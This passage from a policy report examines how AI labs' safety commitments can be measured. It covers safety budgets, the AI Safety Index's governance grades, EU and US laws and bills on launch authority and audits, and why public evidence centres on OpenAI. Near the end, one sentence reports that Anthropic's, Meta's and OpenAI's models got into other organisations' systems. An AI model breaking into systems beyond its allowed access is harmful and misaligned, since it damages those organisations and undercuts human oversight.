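| Adding computer security | 400 | 40% |

Each definition is defensible. Computer security could count as safety spending because it stops thieves from copying a dangerous model, or be left out because a company with no interest in AI safety would pay for it anyway. A lab that wanted to look committed could choose the last row, and a critic could choose the first.

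Spending figures also depend on accounting. A lab that buys $500 million of chips can report the whole sum in the first year or spread it over five years at $100 million a year. *Congress moves at tech pace* reports that the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, defines spending on AI development regardless of how a company's accounts treat the money. Compute needs similar rules. The Office of Congresswoman Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that the bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and that later substantial modifications count towards the total. A lab reporting its safety compute would have to settle similar questions, such as whether to include a training run that makes a model both safer and more capable.

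Even with an agreed definition of safety staff, headcount wouldn't be a good guide to commitment. A lab could meet a headcount target by hiring junior staff to run routine tests, or by retitling people it already employs. Headcount will also become less informative as AI systems do more of the research, because ten people with plenty of compute may then accomplish more than a hundred without it.

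An auditor could still learn a lot from a budget, because payroll and chip-use records exist for other reasons and are harder to fake than a log of objections. Not For Private Gain asks OpenAI for "specific numbers" on the support it gives the SSC, so that outsiders can follow them from year to year. Consistent figures would show whether the support was growing, but not whether it was enough.

### What the Safety Index grades

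The *AI Safety Index* covers authority in much more detail than money. None of its 37 indicators measures what a company spends on its own safety work. Its section on risk governance records who makes launch decisions, who advises, who audits the process and who oversees it. The reviewers who grade the companies recommended that OpenAI "Remove leadership's ability to override the Safety Advisory Group". They also asked Google DeepMind to clarify who has authority, because they couldn't tell which internal body could halt a deployment independently of its executives.

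However, no single grade measures decision authority alone. Launch decisions fall under "Safety Frameworks", where Anthropic received a B-, OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. "Governance & Accountability" covers company structure and whistleblowing, and Anthropic received a B, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C-. Reviewers chose their own weights within each category, so a detailed account of risks could make up for a weak rule on who decides.

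The reviewers also relied mainly on public documents and the companies' own answers. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify individual claims, and that it is hard to tell whether a company has poor practices or just discloses little. Its grades therefore reflect formal authority more than real authority. SaferAI, a nonprofit, publishes its own ratings of safety frameworks, but the Index uses SaferAI's indicators for that category, so agreement between the two ratings would be weaker confirmation than agreement between independent ones.

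### What laws and proposals require

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to covering both authority and resources. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The quotations below from the code and the state laws use the wording in the Future of Life Institute's summary.

| Instrument | Operative words | Authority or resources |
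|---|---|---|
| EU code, Measure 8.1 | "clearly define, assign and document systemic-risk responsibilities" | Authority, in part |
| EU code, Measure 8.2 | "appropriate human, financial and computational resources" | Resources |
| EU code, Measure 8.3 | "healthy risk culture" | Neither directly, but supports both |
| California's SB 53 | "instituting internal governance practices" | Authority, in part |
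| Illinois's SB 315 | "independent audit of compliance" | Neither directly; checks the lab's promises |
| SAFE AI Act (proposed) | "targeted emergency authority to stop dangerous models" | Authority for the government |

Under Measure 8.2, people responsible for managing risk must have access to information as well as staff, money and compute. Access to information matters because a committee that can stop a launch also needs to know which launches to stop. In its April 2026 framework, Meta promises its Director of Alignment and Risk "human, financial, and computational resources", which closely follows the code's wording. Measure 8.3 lists protection from retaliation and structural independence as examples of a healthy culture. But the code doesn't require a lab to give anyone on its safety staff a veto, so a lab could assign every responsibility clearly and still leave the launch decision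 to its chief executive.

The code also requires companies to record important risk decisions and their reasons, keep the records for at least ten years, and give them to the EU's AI Office on request. The office could check who approved a launch and perhaps work out the SSC's missing rate, but the public would learn this only if the office published it.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires large developers to describe their internal governance and how they review safety evidence before a launch. It doesn't set a minimum safety budget or specify who must have the authority to block a launch. Because the law can penalize developers for breaking their own frameworks but doesn't require strong commitments, it gives them a reason to promise little. This may explain why the framework OpenAI wrote for the law promises less than its older Preparedness Framework. For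 instance, OpenAI writes only that it "may solicit and obtain input" from outside experts.

This problem could spread. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus among regulators on published safety frameworks, and Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California carries out SB 53 will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad. California could reduce the problem by asking companies for their numbers of launches, reviews and exceptions, which are harder to keep vague.

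Illinois's SB 315 adds an annual third-party audit. An auditor could catch a lab that skipped a review its framework required. But if the framework lets the chief executive reject the safety staff's advice, the lab will still pass even if that happens every time.

The SAFE AI Act goes further. The discussion draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Celeste Maloy, one of the sponsors, says the bill "brings in an outside set of eyes to check their work" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). The evaluators could read the objection log, compare it with what testers told them, and see when the final results arrived. The announcement doesn't mention new powers for a lab's own safety staff, and most of the bill's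 measures would take 18 months to start.

Government evaluators would need resources of their own. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this point about a different proposal, a review by CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI. To be strong, that review would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. The institute adds that because there are only about five frontier labs, government assessment could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

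The White House is relying on auditors the labs hire themselves, and has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to find them. News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits too, but that lawmakers are still learning about the job and its pitfalls. One pitfall is that an auditor who depends on a lab for work may be reluctant to criticise it. Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that it pays its outside testers but never makes payment conditional on their conclusions. A tester may still worry that the company won't hire it again.

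### Why most of the evidence concerns OpenAI

Most of the known disputes over launches were at OpenAI, partly because Elon Musk, a cofounder, sued it, and directors and former employees testified under oath. Their testimony gave only a partial view of OpenAI's safety decisions because the case concerned its charitable mission, and lawyers raised delayed models only when doing so helped their side. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told them, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. The lawyers also had little reason to ask how Musk's own company, xAI, approves a launch.

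Because OpenAI began as a nonprofit, two attorneys general also had a say in its structure. An unusual number of its safety staff have left and described what they saw. Google DeepMind has faced no comparable trial over its mission. The public knows that Meta overruled its staff mainly because New Mexico sued the company.

DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral have almost no public record. Some of the Index's reviewers found too little to evaluate, while others pointed out that nobody had reported any retaliation at these companies. All three received an F for governance and accountability. That grade may be fair for companies that publish so little, but it isn't evidence that they treat objectors worse than OpenAI does.

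The absence of public reports that a lab overruled safety objections can be weak evidence that it overruled none, especially if the lab is secretive. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an outsider thinks it equally likely that a lab overruled ten serious objections last year or none. If the lab leaks often, so that each overruled objection has a 30% chance of becoming public, and nothing comes out, the outsider can be about 97% confident that there were none. At a secretive lab where the chance is only 2%, ten overruled objections would all stay hidden 82% of the time, so hearing nothing raises the outsider's confidence only from 50% to 55%.

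OpenAI may still have a worse record than its competitors. Anthropic's and Meta's models also got into other organisations' systems, but Not For Private Gain calls OpenAI's incident arguably the most serious in scope, sophistication and impact. Critics can reasonably hold that breach against OpenAI, but they have much less basis for saying that it overrules its safety staff more often than Google DeepMind or xAI does, because neither of those companies has published a count of objections.
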